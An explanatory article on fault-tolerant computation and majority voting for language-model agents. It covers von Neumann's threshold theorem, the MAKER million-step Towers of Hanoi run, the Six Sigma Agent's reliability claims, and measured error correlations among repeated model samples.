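# Do language-model agent errors behave like random gate noise?

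## What does a threshold theorem promise, and what does it assume about errors?

A threshold theorem shows that a machine made of unreliable parts can complete a computation of any length correctly with high probability, as long as each part's failure rate is below a fixed threshold. The machine does this through redundancy, repeating the same work several times and comparing the results as it goes. John von Neumann proved the earliest theorem of this kind, for logic circuits, in the 1950s, and mathematicians have since proved versions for other models of computation.

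A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and passes the output of each call on to the rest of the run. Each call is a *step*. Long tasks take thousands of steps, and small error rates compound. If one step in a hundred goes wrong and no error is later corrected, a run of 100 steps ends correctly 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Since 2025, several groups have used the reasoning of threshold theorems to keep errors from compounding, and one of their systems completed more than a million steps without an error. The theorems apply to these systems only if agents' errors meet the assumptions that the proofs make about gate errors.

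### A vote among copies

Take three copies of a component, feed them the same input, and keep whichever answer at least two of them give. Suppose that the answer is a single bit and that each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the other two. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3x²(1 − x), or if all three are, which has probability x³. Together these make

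3x² − 2x³.

If three copies err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. If they err 1% of the time, the vote errs about 0.03% of the time. The vote is wrong only when at least two copies err, so its error rate is roughly proportional to the square of a single copy's when errors are rare.

The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out the same reasoning for human voters in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the members judge independently, and each is right with the same probability above 1/2, the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who err 10% of the time, a majority of five errs 0.86% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the probability of a correct majority instead approaches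 zero, and a single voter does better than any larger group. For example, three voters who are each wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 65% of the time. The theorem also depends on independence, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on populations of small language models, notes that positive correlation among voters reduces the advantage of a majority and can eliminate it.

### When the voting gate fails too

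Condorcet could assume that votes are counted correctly, but a circuit designer cannot, because the gate that takes the vote is as unreliable as the gates whose outputs it compares. Von Neumann (1952) addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of five lectures given at Caltech and published in 1956. In his model, each gate gives the opposite of its correct output with a fixed probability ε, independently of all other gates. This random flipping is called *gate noise*.

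Uncorrected gate noise destroys information. Von Neumann's example is a memory element that holds one bit by feeding its output back into itself. If the gate errs with probability ε on each cycle, the amount by which the bit's chance of being correct exceeds 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each time. With ε at 1%, the bit has only a 57% chance of being correct after 100 cycles, and that chance eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

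Now put a noisy voting gate after three copies that are each wrong with probability x. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate flips it. Writing V for 3x² − 2x³, this gives (1 − ε)V + ε(1 − V), or

x' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

Triplicate the whole arrangement, vote again, and x' takes the place of x. The error after many rounds depends on where this repetition settles. Here are four rounds from a starting error of 10%, for three levels of gate noise:

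| Round | ε = 1% | ε = 15% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.74% | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.40% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 24.1% | 33.7% |
| Long run | 1.03% | 31.1% | 50% |

With gates that fail 1% of the time, the error rate settles near 1.03%, slightly above the noise of the last gate. It can never fall below that gate's own noise, since some gate must produce the final output, a limit von Neumann pointed out before he began the construction. When gates fail 15% of the time, the vote still preserves some information, though the bit is wrong almost a third of the time, and at 20% it preserves none.

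The threshold is ε = 1/6. If x = 1/2 − a, where a is the margin over a coin toss, the recursion becomes a' = (1 − 2ε)(3a/2 − 2a³). When a is small, the cubic term is negligible, so in each round the vote multiplies the margin by about 3/2 and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The product of these two factors exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. Above that value, the margin shrinks every round, so adding rounds doesn't help.

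Holding a bit steady is easier than computing with it. A vote works because its three inputs should agree. The inputs to a computing gate may correctly differ, so voting can't remove their errors and the error rates add up, to at most ε + 3x for three inputs, where ε is the gate's own failure rate and x is the error rate of each input. Von Neumann therefore alternated layers of computation with layers of voting. His proof then required ε below 0.73%, and for a final error of 2% the gates could fail no more than 0.41% of the time. Each further layer of the original circuit tripled the number of parts, so a computation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

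Von Neumann's remedy, *multiplexing*, carries each bit on a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as 0 if at most 7% are. After each operation, a layer of restoring gates pulls the bundle back toward the nearer extreme. With ε at 0.5%, he estimated the probability that one such operation malfunctions at 2.7% for 1,000 wires and 1.6 in ten billion for 10,000. By his estimate, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would average eight hours between errors if it were multiplexed 14,000 times, which was impractical in 1952. But modern summaries, such as the one in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), describe the necessary redundancy as growing only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. A run a thousand times longer therefore needs a fixed amount of extra redundancy at each point, provided that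 the noise is below the threshold and meets the theorem's statistical assumptions.

### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's 1/6 came from one particular scheme, and a better arrangement of gates might have tolerated more noise. In *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1988) proved a limit below 1/2 for *formulas*, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. He tracked how much information about an input survives on its way to the output. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information that reaches it, but a gate with k inputs can combine information from all of them. If k(1 − 2ε) is 1 or less, the information shrinks away as the formula gets deeper. For gates with three inputs, this rules out reliable computation when ε is 1/3 or more. Pippenger also proved that a reliable formula must be deeper than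 a noiseless one, and therefore slower.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, closed the gap between 1/6 and 1/3. They showed that formulas of three-input gates can compute every function reliably if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or more. They note that the result below 1/6 requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε. The construction depends on knowing how often inputs are wrong, so a gate that is sometimes better than expected can make it fail. If ε is only an upper bound, the guarantee they could cite holds only up to 8.4%. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas of k-input gates for any odd k. It is 1/6 for three inputs and 23.3% for five. For two-input gates, Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of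 2-input gates*, established a limit of about 8.9%.

There is no single threshold, because its value depends on the gates, the layout, and how precisely the designer knows the error rate. Nobody knows a language model's error rate exactly.

### Independence is more than the proofs need

Von Neumann assumed that gates fail independently. Any correlation between an agent's errors would violate that assumption, but later proofs rely on weaker ones.

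The weaker condition comes from work on *cellular automata*, grids of cells in which each cell recomputes its state at every tick from the states of its neighbours. The mathematician Andrei Toom found a simple rule that protects information in such a grid: each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Peter Gács and others built fault-tolerant machines on this and related ideas. In *A reliable Turing machine* (2021), Çapuni and Gács state the condition on the noise in one line. Let Noise be the random set of all the places and times at which something fails. The noise is *ε-bounded* if, for every finite set A of places and times,

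P(everything in A fails) ≤ ε^|A|,

where |A| is the number of elements in A. A given pair may fail together with probability at most ε², a given triple with probability at most ε³, and so on. Under this condition Çapuni and Gács construct a machine with a single processing unit that carries out arbitrarily long computations, with a probability of error at any late moment that stays proportional to ε. Their machine has something in common with an agent, in that one active unit works serially on a large memory, though they had to assume that faults strike only the unit's operations and never the memory directly.

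*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) traces a wrong value in a cell back through the neighbours that outvoted the correct value to the original failures. The trace forms a tree. Gács proves that a tree with n failures has at most 4(n − 1) edges, so the number of possible trees grows by at most a constant factor with each extra failure. The proof assumes that any n specified failures have probability at most εⁿ, so each tree with n failures also has probability at most εⁿ. Independence is one way to satisfy that assumption. If ε is small enough, these probabilities shrink faster than the number of trees grows, and their sum over all trees stays below 96ε. This proof needs ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is probably a poor guide to where the rule actually breaks down.

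The joint condition also holds if each step fails with probability at most ε whatever happened before it, because multiplying these conditional probabilities along the run gives at most ε^|A| for any set A of successive steps. Failures may still depend on one another in complicated ways. The joint condition by itself even allows one failure to make the next certain, as long as such pairs are rare enough to begin with.

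The condition that any r given copies all fail together with probability at most ε^r rules out a common cause that makes any number of copies fail with the same probability. Suppose that a model answers about 1% of steps wrongly, and that most of these errors are scattered at random, but that one step in a thousand is worded so misleadingly that every copy of the model gets it wrong. The error rate of a single copy does not reveal this problem. Three copies fail together about once in a thousand steps, while an ε of 1% allows this only once in a million. To satisfy the condition, ε would have to be 10% for three copies, 25% for five, 50% for ten and 71% for twenty, and no value below 1 works for groups of every size. A majority vote of any size still fails on one step in a thousand, or about a thousand times in a run of a million steps.

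Measuring an agent's per-step error rate is not enough to test this condition. The tester also has to count how often two, three and five copies fail on the same step and check that each further copy makes a joint failure rarer by a roughly constant factor. Evidence against the condition is much easier to get than evidence for it. Over 10,000 steps, the misleading wording in the example would cause about ten triple failures, when the condition allows an average of only 0.01, so the tester would notice. A test of the same length with no triple failures would still be far from confirming a rate of one in a million.

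### From gates to steps

In the agent version of the theorem, steps replace gates. Gate noise becomes the *per-step error rate* e, the probability that a step's output is wrong given that its input was right. The copies become *samples*, several outputs drawn from a model for the same step, and a vote over the samples replaces the voting gate.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) contains a theorem of this form. It treats a run as a chain of n dependent calls in which no later call repairs an error. At each step there are at most A possible wrong outputs, and the correct output is more probable than any of them by at least a margin γ. If the samples are independent, then 2 ln(An/δ)/γ² samples per step keep the probability of an error anywhere in the chain below δ. With A = 10, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, a million-step run needs 166 samples per step, and a billion-step run needs about 220. The number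 of samples per step depends on the length of the run only through its logarithm, as in circuits.

Agents have one advantage over von Neumann's circuits, which is that an ordinary program can compare and count the samples with an error rate negligible next to a language model's. Without noise in the vote, the recursion simplifies to x' = 3x² − 2x³. The error rate then tends to zero from any starting point below 1/2, and the 1/6 limit disappears. Some form of that limit would return if another model call had to decide which samples agree. When a program counts the votes, only the conditions on the errors themselves remain, and five of them are relevant to agents.

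1. Each step has a defined correct output. A gate has a truth table, which settles what counts as a failure before the gate ever runs. An agent's step needs a *specification* that does the same.

2. The set of possible outputs is small. Von Neumann's gates had two outputs, so three copies always produced a majority. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends his construction to larger but still finite alphabets, and *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) calls the restriction to two states "essential" to its version of Toom's theorem.

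3. The error rate stays below a fixed bound whatever has happened so far in the run. Von Neumann himself described a constant ε as "an unrealistic assumption", since real components may change with their previous history or with time. He also worried about circuits with feedback, in which "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them".

4. Joint failures become rarer geometrically as the number of copies grows. A bound on each sample given the history of the run does not secure this, because samples of the same step share that history and may all stumble over the same thing in it.

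5. No adversary places the errors. In the model of Çapuni and Gács a group of faults can leave a long stretch of memory rewritten in an arbitrarily "malicious" way, but chance decides when the faults occur. An opponent who picks the moment is a different matter, and Çapuni and Gács set their model apart from those that cap the number of faults and let an adversary place them.

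## How has the theorem been applied to language-model agents?

MAKER, a system built by researchers at the IT services company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, completed more than a million steps without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER gives each step its own model call, samples that call several times, discards samples that show signs of confusion, and takes a vote among the rest.

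Its test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 63 moves for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded up to five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that.

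### How MAKER works

Each model call receives a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program reads both from the output and counts the pair as one vote. The program keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, then records the winning move and passes the winning position to the next call. If k is 3, a vote can end 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2.

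This rule resembles the sequential probability ratio test, which collects observations one at a time and stops once they clearly favour one hypothesis. Easy steps finish after k samples, and only disputed steps need more.

Before counting a sample's answer as a vote, the program discards any output that breaks the required format or exceeds a length limit. Meyerson and colleagues call these two warning signs red flags. A confused model tends to write too much. In one sample, from step 539,011, the model treated a disk as movable although another disk lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy allows exactly one, and kept rechecking the same pegs until it ran out of space. Samples longer than about 700 tokens (words or fragments of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with something like one in a thousand for shorter ones. The format check also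 confirms that the reported position contains each of the twenty disks exactly once, so it catches some wrong answers. Red flags were also meant to remove mistakes that several samples of a step share.

### How many votes a run needs

The formulas for MAKER assume the worst case for a vote, in which all the wrong samples give the same answer, so the wrong votes are not split. Each sample is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, and the vote ends when one of the two answers leads by k votes.

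Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. It has k more wrong votes than the original and k fewer right ones, so its probability is (e/(1 − e))^k times the original's. The same factor applies to every sequence. The wrong answer therefore wins (e/(1 − e))^k times as often as the right one, and

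P(vote is correct) = 1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k).

A run of s steps in which any mistake is fatal succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. For the model that MAKER used, the researchers estimated e at 0.0022. Over 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead k | Expected number of lost votes | Probability of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,300 | effectively 0 |
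| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

Increasing k from 2 to 3 turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. This result is fairly robust to errors in the estimate of e. If the true e were twice the estimate, k = 3 would still succeed 91% of the time, but if it were 1%, k = 3 would succeed only 34% of the time.

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. With e at 0.0022, a run a thousand times longer needs a lead about 1.1 votes larger. For a 95% chance of success, k = 3 is enough for a million steps and k = 4 for a billion. The average number of samples per step is close to k/(1 − 2e), which is just over three for the million-step run, or about 3.2 million samples in total. The total number of samples therefore grows in proportion to s ln s. If only a fraction v of the samples pass the red-flag check, that number rises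 by a factor of 1/v. The samples for one step can run in parallel, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to s.

No method that relies on sampling alone can improve on this growth rate in general. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves this with a task in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error. On that task, a method that only samples each step needs a number of calls proportional to n log n for n steps, even if it can stop early on easy steps. A perfect check of each step would remove the logarithm. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a threshold theorem based on checking, in which the verifier's quality has the same role as the gate error rate in von Neumann's theorem.

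### Why each call covers only one step

Suppose each call covered m steps instead of one, and the program voted on whole sequences of m moves. A sample would support the right answer only if all m moves were right, which has probability (1 − e)^m. Wrong sequences rarely match one another, so most samples would be votes for an answer that never appears again, and the program would have to keep sampling until the right sequence had appeared often enough to win.

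In MAKER's cost formula, assigning m steps to each call instead of one multiplies the expense by 1/(1 − e)^(m − 1), where e is the error rate per step. This factor grows exponentially with m. With e at 0.0022, it is only 1.2 for calls of 100 steps, but 9 for 1,000 steps and 3.7 billion for 10,000. Longer calls leave fewer votes to win, which slightly lowers k, the lead an answer needs to win a vote, but that saving is trivial by comparison. By this formula, calls of a few dozen steps would have cost about the same as single steps, and the increase becomes large only as m approaches 1/e, or about 450 steps. However, the formula holds e constant within a call. Meyerson and colleagues expect a model to become less reliable as its own earlier output fills the context, in which case long calls would become expensive sooner.

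Splitting a task does not itself correct any errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the inputs of a gate in von Neumann's scheme are redundant copies, whereas each agent in a tree that divides up a task does a different part of the work, so no other agent can outvote it. MAKER's redundancy comes entirely from the repeated samples, and the small steps make those samples easy to compare.

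Small steps also have a drawback, since each call has to receive everything it needs from earlier ones. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the trade-off between the errors that long contexts cause and the information that each handoff can lose. At an illustrative loss of about 2% per handoff, only about 14% of runs would survive 100 handoffs. They also measured both effects for one model on a ledger-reconciliation task. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of agents, each handling five transactions, would overtake a single agent at a depth of about 10 transactions. The chain outperformed the single agent at every depth they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions).

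In the Towers of Hanoi, a handoff need not lose any information, because the next step needs only the position of the disks and the previous move. Voting could not have repaired a lossy handoff, because all the samples of the next step would be based on the same incomplete summary.

### Calibration

The strategy fixes the right answer to every step, so the researchers could test steps in isolation. They drew steps at random, gave a model the correct position, and compared its answer with the known one. They did this for ten model settings, without red flags and with a program that repaired common formatting errors. Meyerson and colleagues then calculated the lead and the cost that a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle would require:

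| Model | Error rate e | Required k | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (low) | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 1.0 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Qwen-3 | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
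| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none | none |

The model with the lowest estimated cost was gpt-oss-20B, a small model with open weights. It erred 16 times as often as gpt-4.1-mini, but its low price per token more than offset the cost of the extra votes. The proprietary model with the lowest price, gpt-4.1-nano, would need about 100 samples per step. Voting could not help Llama 3.2 3B, which got every step wrong.

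The error rates barely changed as the researchers added disks to the puzzle, which matters because the formula uses a single error rate, e, for the whole run.

### The million-step run

The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because the service hosting gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. They set k to 3 and the length limit to 750 tokens. For each step, the program drew at least three samples in parallel, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

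After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. A simpler rule, where the first answer to reach three votes wins, would also have produced a perfect run. A few steps were much harder than average, including step 10,241, which took 18 rounds before the correct answer won.

The researchers decided where each step began and ended, had each call output the exact position of all twenty disks for the next one, and wrote the strategy into every prompt. If the previous move did not move disk 1, the smallest disk, the model should move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. In each call, the model therefore had to apply one of two rules and copy a list of twenty numbers without error.

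Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out very long sequences of steps, and deliberately did not test whether models can work out the plan.

They also tested a version that finds its own steps, in preliminary experiments on multiplication. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. Further calls solve the smallest pieces, and the solutions are also put to a vote. Using gpt-4.1-mini, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test, and its success rate on six-digit numbers reached 95% as k increased. A program still counts the votes, but each vote is a language model's judgement of which candidate is best,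 so a correct candidate can lose if the models judge wrongly.

### Why the limit is one half

MAKER's formula depends on the ratio e/(1 − e). If e is below 1/2, the ratio is below 1, and raising k can make the probability of a lost vote as small as desired. If e is 1/2 or more, extra votes don't help, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. The 1/2 threshold assumes the worst case, in which all wrong samples agree. If wrong samples scatter over many different answers, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. In both cases, the condition applies to each step separately, so a low average error rate doesn't prevent failure on a step where most samples make the same mistake.

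MAKER counts votes with an ordinary program that checks whether two short lists are identical and adds one to a counter. It has none of the noisy voting gates that led to von Neumann's lower limit of 1/6.

The counting still has to be reliable, because nothing later in the run would repair a miscount. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the counter can fail on at most about one step in 20 million. Ordinary software easily meets that standard, but a language model would fall far short. If a single call to gpt-4.1-mini had picked the winner of each vote with a 0.22% error rate, it would have chosen wrongly on about 2,300 steps, however many samples it had to choose from. MAKER can therefore tolerate error rates near 1/2 only because its answers are simple enough for a program to compare exactly.

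### The Six Sigma Agent

Most office work produces answers that are harder to compare. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use voting to check invoices, route customer support tickets and extract clauses from contracts. They work in the research group of Lyzr, a software vendor, and named their system after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

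A planning module divides a task into small actions, and the system draws five samples for each action, preferably from different models. Two correct answers may use different words, so software converts every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the samples, a language model picks the best answer in that group. If not, the system draws up to four more samples and tries again, up to a total of 13 samples.

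The argument for the system's reliability depends on three stated assumptions. First, separate calls err independently, so if each sample is wrong with probability e, two samples are both wrong with probability e². Second, e is less than 1/2. Third, wrong samples tend to differ. If an action has Y possible outputs, the probability that all the wrong samples give the same output is at most 1/(Y − 1).

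With five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong if three, four or five of them err. The probability is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.116%. Five such voters would therefore beat a single model that is wrong 1% of the time. This sum treats all wrong answers as votes for the same one, so it needs only the assumption of independence.

Patel and colleagues report 1,100 defects per million with five samples and 3.4, the Six Sigma standard, with up to 13. They explain in an appendix that these rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so the rates are calculated from the assumptions, not counted from observed errors. The formula doesn't produce 3.4 either. For 13 voters at 5% error, it gives about 1.0 defects per million, and only if all 13 vote on every action. The system usually stops at five. Under the same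 assumptions, four or five of the first five samples will be wrong on about 30 actions in a million, and the system will accept the wrong answer at once. These errors alone are about nine times the Six Sigma standard.

The reported disagreements also fit poorly with independent errors at a 5% rate. A split as close as 3–2 requires at least two of the five samples to err, which would happen on about 2.3% of actions at that rate. But 11% of actions needed extra samples. Either the grouping separated answers that meant the same thing, or the samples were wrong on some actions far more often than 5% of the time.

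Patel and colleagues do analyse correlated errors. They suppose that with probability ρ all samples succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they err independently. If P is the error rate of an independent vote, the error rate becomes

(1 − ρ)P + ρe.

They put ρ at about 0.08 for models from different companies. With e at 5%, the last term is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, and adding voters does not reduce it. They nevertheless conclude that eleven voters could meet the Six Sigma standard even with a ρ of about 0.99. Under their formula, eleven voters produce 5.8 defects per million with no correlation, which already misses the standard, and thirteen voters meet it only if ρ is below about 0.005%.

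The system also brings back some of the noise that MAKER's exact counting removes. Two invoice totals that differ by one digit may have similar embeddings. If the system groups them together, the language model that makes the final choice has to tell them apart, and the binomial formula doesn't account for that model's errors.

### Which assumptions each system meets

The five conditions that the threshold theorems place on errors compare with the two systems as follows:

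| Condition | MAKER | Six Sigma Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has a defined correct output | By design: the strategy fixes one right move and position | Stated in the definition of an action; untested for judgements such as how urgent a ticket is |
| The set of outputs is small | Stated as a race between two answers, the worst case; by design, a fixed format allows exact matching | Not stated; grouping by similarity takes its place, with untested accuracy |
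| The error rate stays bounded whatever came before | Stated as a constant e; by design, each call sees only the current position and the last move | Stated as e below 1/2; untested on workflows longer than about eight actions |
| Joint failures become rarer with each copy | Stated as independence; partly tested | Stated as independence; the reported correlation contradicts it |
| No adversary places the errors | Not stated; the puzzle takes in nothing from outside | Stated; untested on tickets and contracts that outsiders write |

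MAKER meets most of these conditions because its designers chose a suitable task, but that choice could not ensure that the condition on joint failures held. All the samples of a step came from one model reading one prompt, and *Cognitive Cells* describes copies of a single fixed model as "a maximally correlated ensemble". The Six Sigma Agent can use several models, but they all read the same description of the action.

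## Do repeated samples from one model fail independently?

When a program sends the same prompt to a model several times, the samples fail independently on any single step, because each output is a separate random draw that doesn't influence the others. Over a whole run, however, the errors are correlated because some steps are harder than others. If the first sample of a step is wrong, the step is probably one of the hard ones, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

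### How uneven difficulty creates correlation

Write q for the probability that a sample errs on one particular step. The per-step error rate e is the average of q over all steps. Two samples of the same step both err with probability q², and the average of q² is e² plus the variance of q. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the resulting correlation between the two samples' errors as

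ρ = Var(q) / (e(1 − e)).

If every step is equally hard, ρ is 0. If the model always gets some steps right and always gets the others wrong, ρ is 1 and further samples add no information.

The joint condition in the threshold theorems caps the probability that r given samples all fail at ε^r. For samples from one model, that probability is the average of q^r over steps, where q is the model's error rate on a step. The hardest steps dominate this average as r grows, so repeated samples can meet the condition for groups of every size only if ε is at least the highest q in the run.

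### Where a growing vote ends up

As the number of samples for a fixed prompt grows, the share that gives each answer approaches that answer's probability. A large vote therefore selects the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often. The probability of losing the vote falls exponentially with the number of samples if the modal answer is right, and approaches 1 if it is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the vote's accuracy tends to the share of questions on which the modal answer is right, and the error that remains is called the *error floor*.

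Consider two imaginary models on steps with two possible answers. Model A never errs on half of the steps and errs 40% of the time on the other half. Model B errs 10% of the time on four steps out of five and 60% of the time on the fifth. Both have an average error rate of 20%. Both also have a ρ of 0.25, and two samples err together on 8% of steps in either case. A majority vote nevertheless treats them very differently:

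| Voters | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% |

Voting corrects all of model A's errors if there are enough voters, because even its hard steps have an error rate below one half. For model B, a few voters are enough to correct the easy steps, but adding more makes the hard steps reliably wrong. A trial with three voters would rank B above A.

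The average error rate and the correlation do limit how much voting can change. On a step with error rate q, an endless vote moves the probability of an error to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the change is the smaller of q and 1 − q. That is never more than 2q(1 − q), and averaging this over all steps gives

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

Fortuna and Bertalanič state this bound for outcomes that are either right or wrong. When e is 20% and ρ is 0.9, a vote of any size can change the error rate by at most 3.2 percentage points in either direction.

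They also use a formula from survey sampling for the *effective number of voters*. For n samples whose errors have correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Eleven voters with a ρ of 0.25 count as 3.1 independent ones, and no number of voters counts as more than 4. The formula describes how precisely a vote share estimates the average accuracy, so it doesn't by itself give the error rate of the vote. Models A and B have the same effective number of voters at every size.

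### A formula for the floor

Calculating a floor requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across steps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model from credit risk. Each step has a difficulty W that all samples share, and each sample has its own random disturbance. Both are standard normal. A sample errs when the sum of the two, weighted by √ρ and √(1 − ρ) respectively, exceeds a cutoff.

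Setting the cutoff at Φ⁻¹(1 − e), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives each sample an overall error rate of e. With endless voters the individual disturbances cancel out, so the majority errs exactly when √ρ W exceeds the cutoff. The error floor is therefore

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √ρ).

With e at 20%, the cutoff is 0.842. If ρ is 0.58, dividing by √0.58 gives 1.105, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.105 about 13.5% of the time. Endless voting removes only about a third of the errors. The same model gives these error rates for smaller votes:

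| Voters | Independent errors | ρ = 0.58 | ρ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 13.5% | 17.9% |

Here ρ is a *latent correlation*, a correlation between the hidden scores rather than the errors. At an error rate of 20%, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 between the errors. Anchan and Sen use the same all-or-nothing form of shared failure as the Six Sigma Agent's formula, which has a floor of ρe, with ρ now the ordinary correlation. At 0.35, that floor is about 7%, roughly half of the 13.5% above, although two samples err together equally often in both cases. Pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine the floor, which depends on the whole distribution of difficulty.

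In the credit-risk model, Li and Hai prove that every rule that uses only the votes has an error floor above zero if the latent correlation is positive for both good and bad cases. They also show that a committee of fixed size behaves more and more like a single voter as the correlation approaches 1.

### Twenty-eight models and 174,384 votes

Li and Hai then measured these correlations. They used four tasks in which a model has to approve or reject something whose status is known:

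- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that may or may not support it
- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic mistake
- 357 short programs, 157 of them altered so that they fail an official test
- 400 answers to questions, some true and some plausible misconceptions

Of the 28 models, 20 were open-weight, from ten families, and eight were available only through an interface. Every model judged each of the 1,557 items once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, where sampling is more random, for a total of 174,384 votes.

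Repeated samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority vote of three samples lowered the loss by an average of 0.001. The loss is the share of good items that a committee rejects plus a weighted share of the bad items that it accepts. Majority voting had an average loss of about 0.60 in the study's main comparison of committees, so sampling the same model three times gave almost no benefit on these tasks. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had lower average latent correlations, 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

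The samples may have disagreed even where the median is 1.00, because the estimate reaches 1 whenever all the disagreements between two runs go in the same direction, for instance if the second run makes every mistake of the first and a few more. The estimates also leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes vary too little to measure. Li and Hai describe the fitted correlations as regularised descriptions of this particular set of models.

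Correlations estimated on half of the items helped predict the losses of committees on the other half. A model with the measured correlations explained 96.7% of the variation in those losses, against 84.0% for a model that assumed independence. The correlations also changed the best voting rule. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of required approvals as if errors were independent lowered the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the correlations lowered it to 50.77. Most of the gain came from weighing how bad each kind of mistake is, which doesn't require knowing how errors are correlated.

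Under their theory, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval with a few dissenters, if models err together more strongly on bad items than on good ones. A shared mistake is then the more likely source of complete agreement.

### Votes on hard questions

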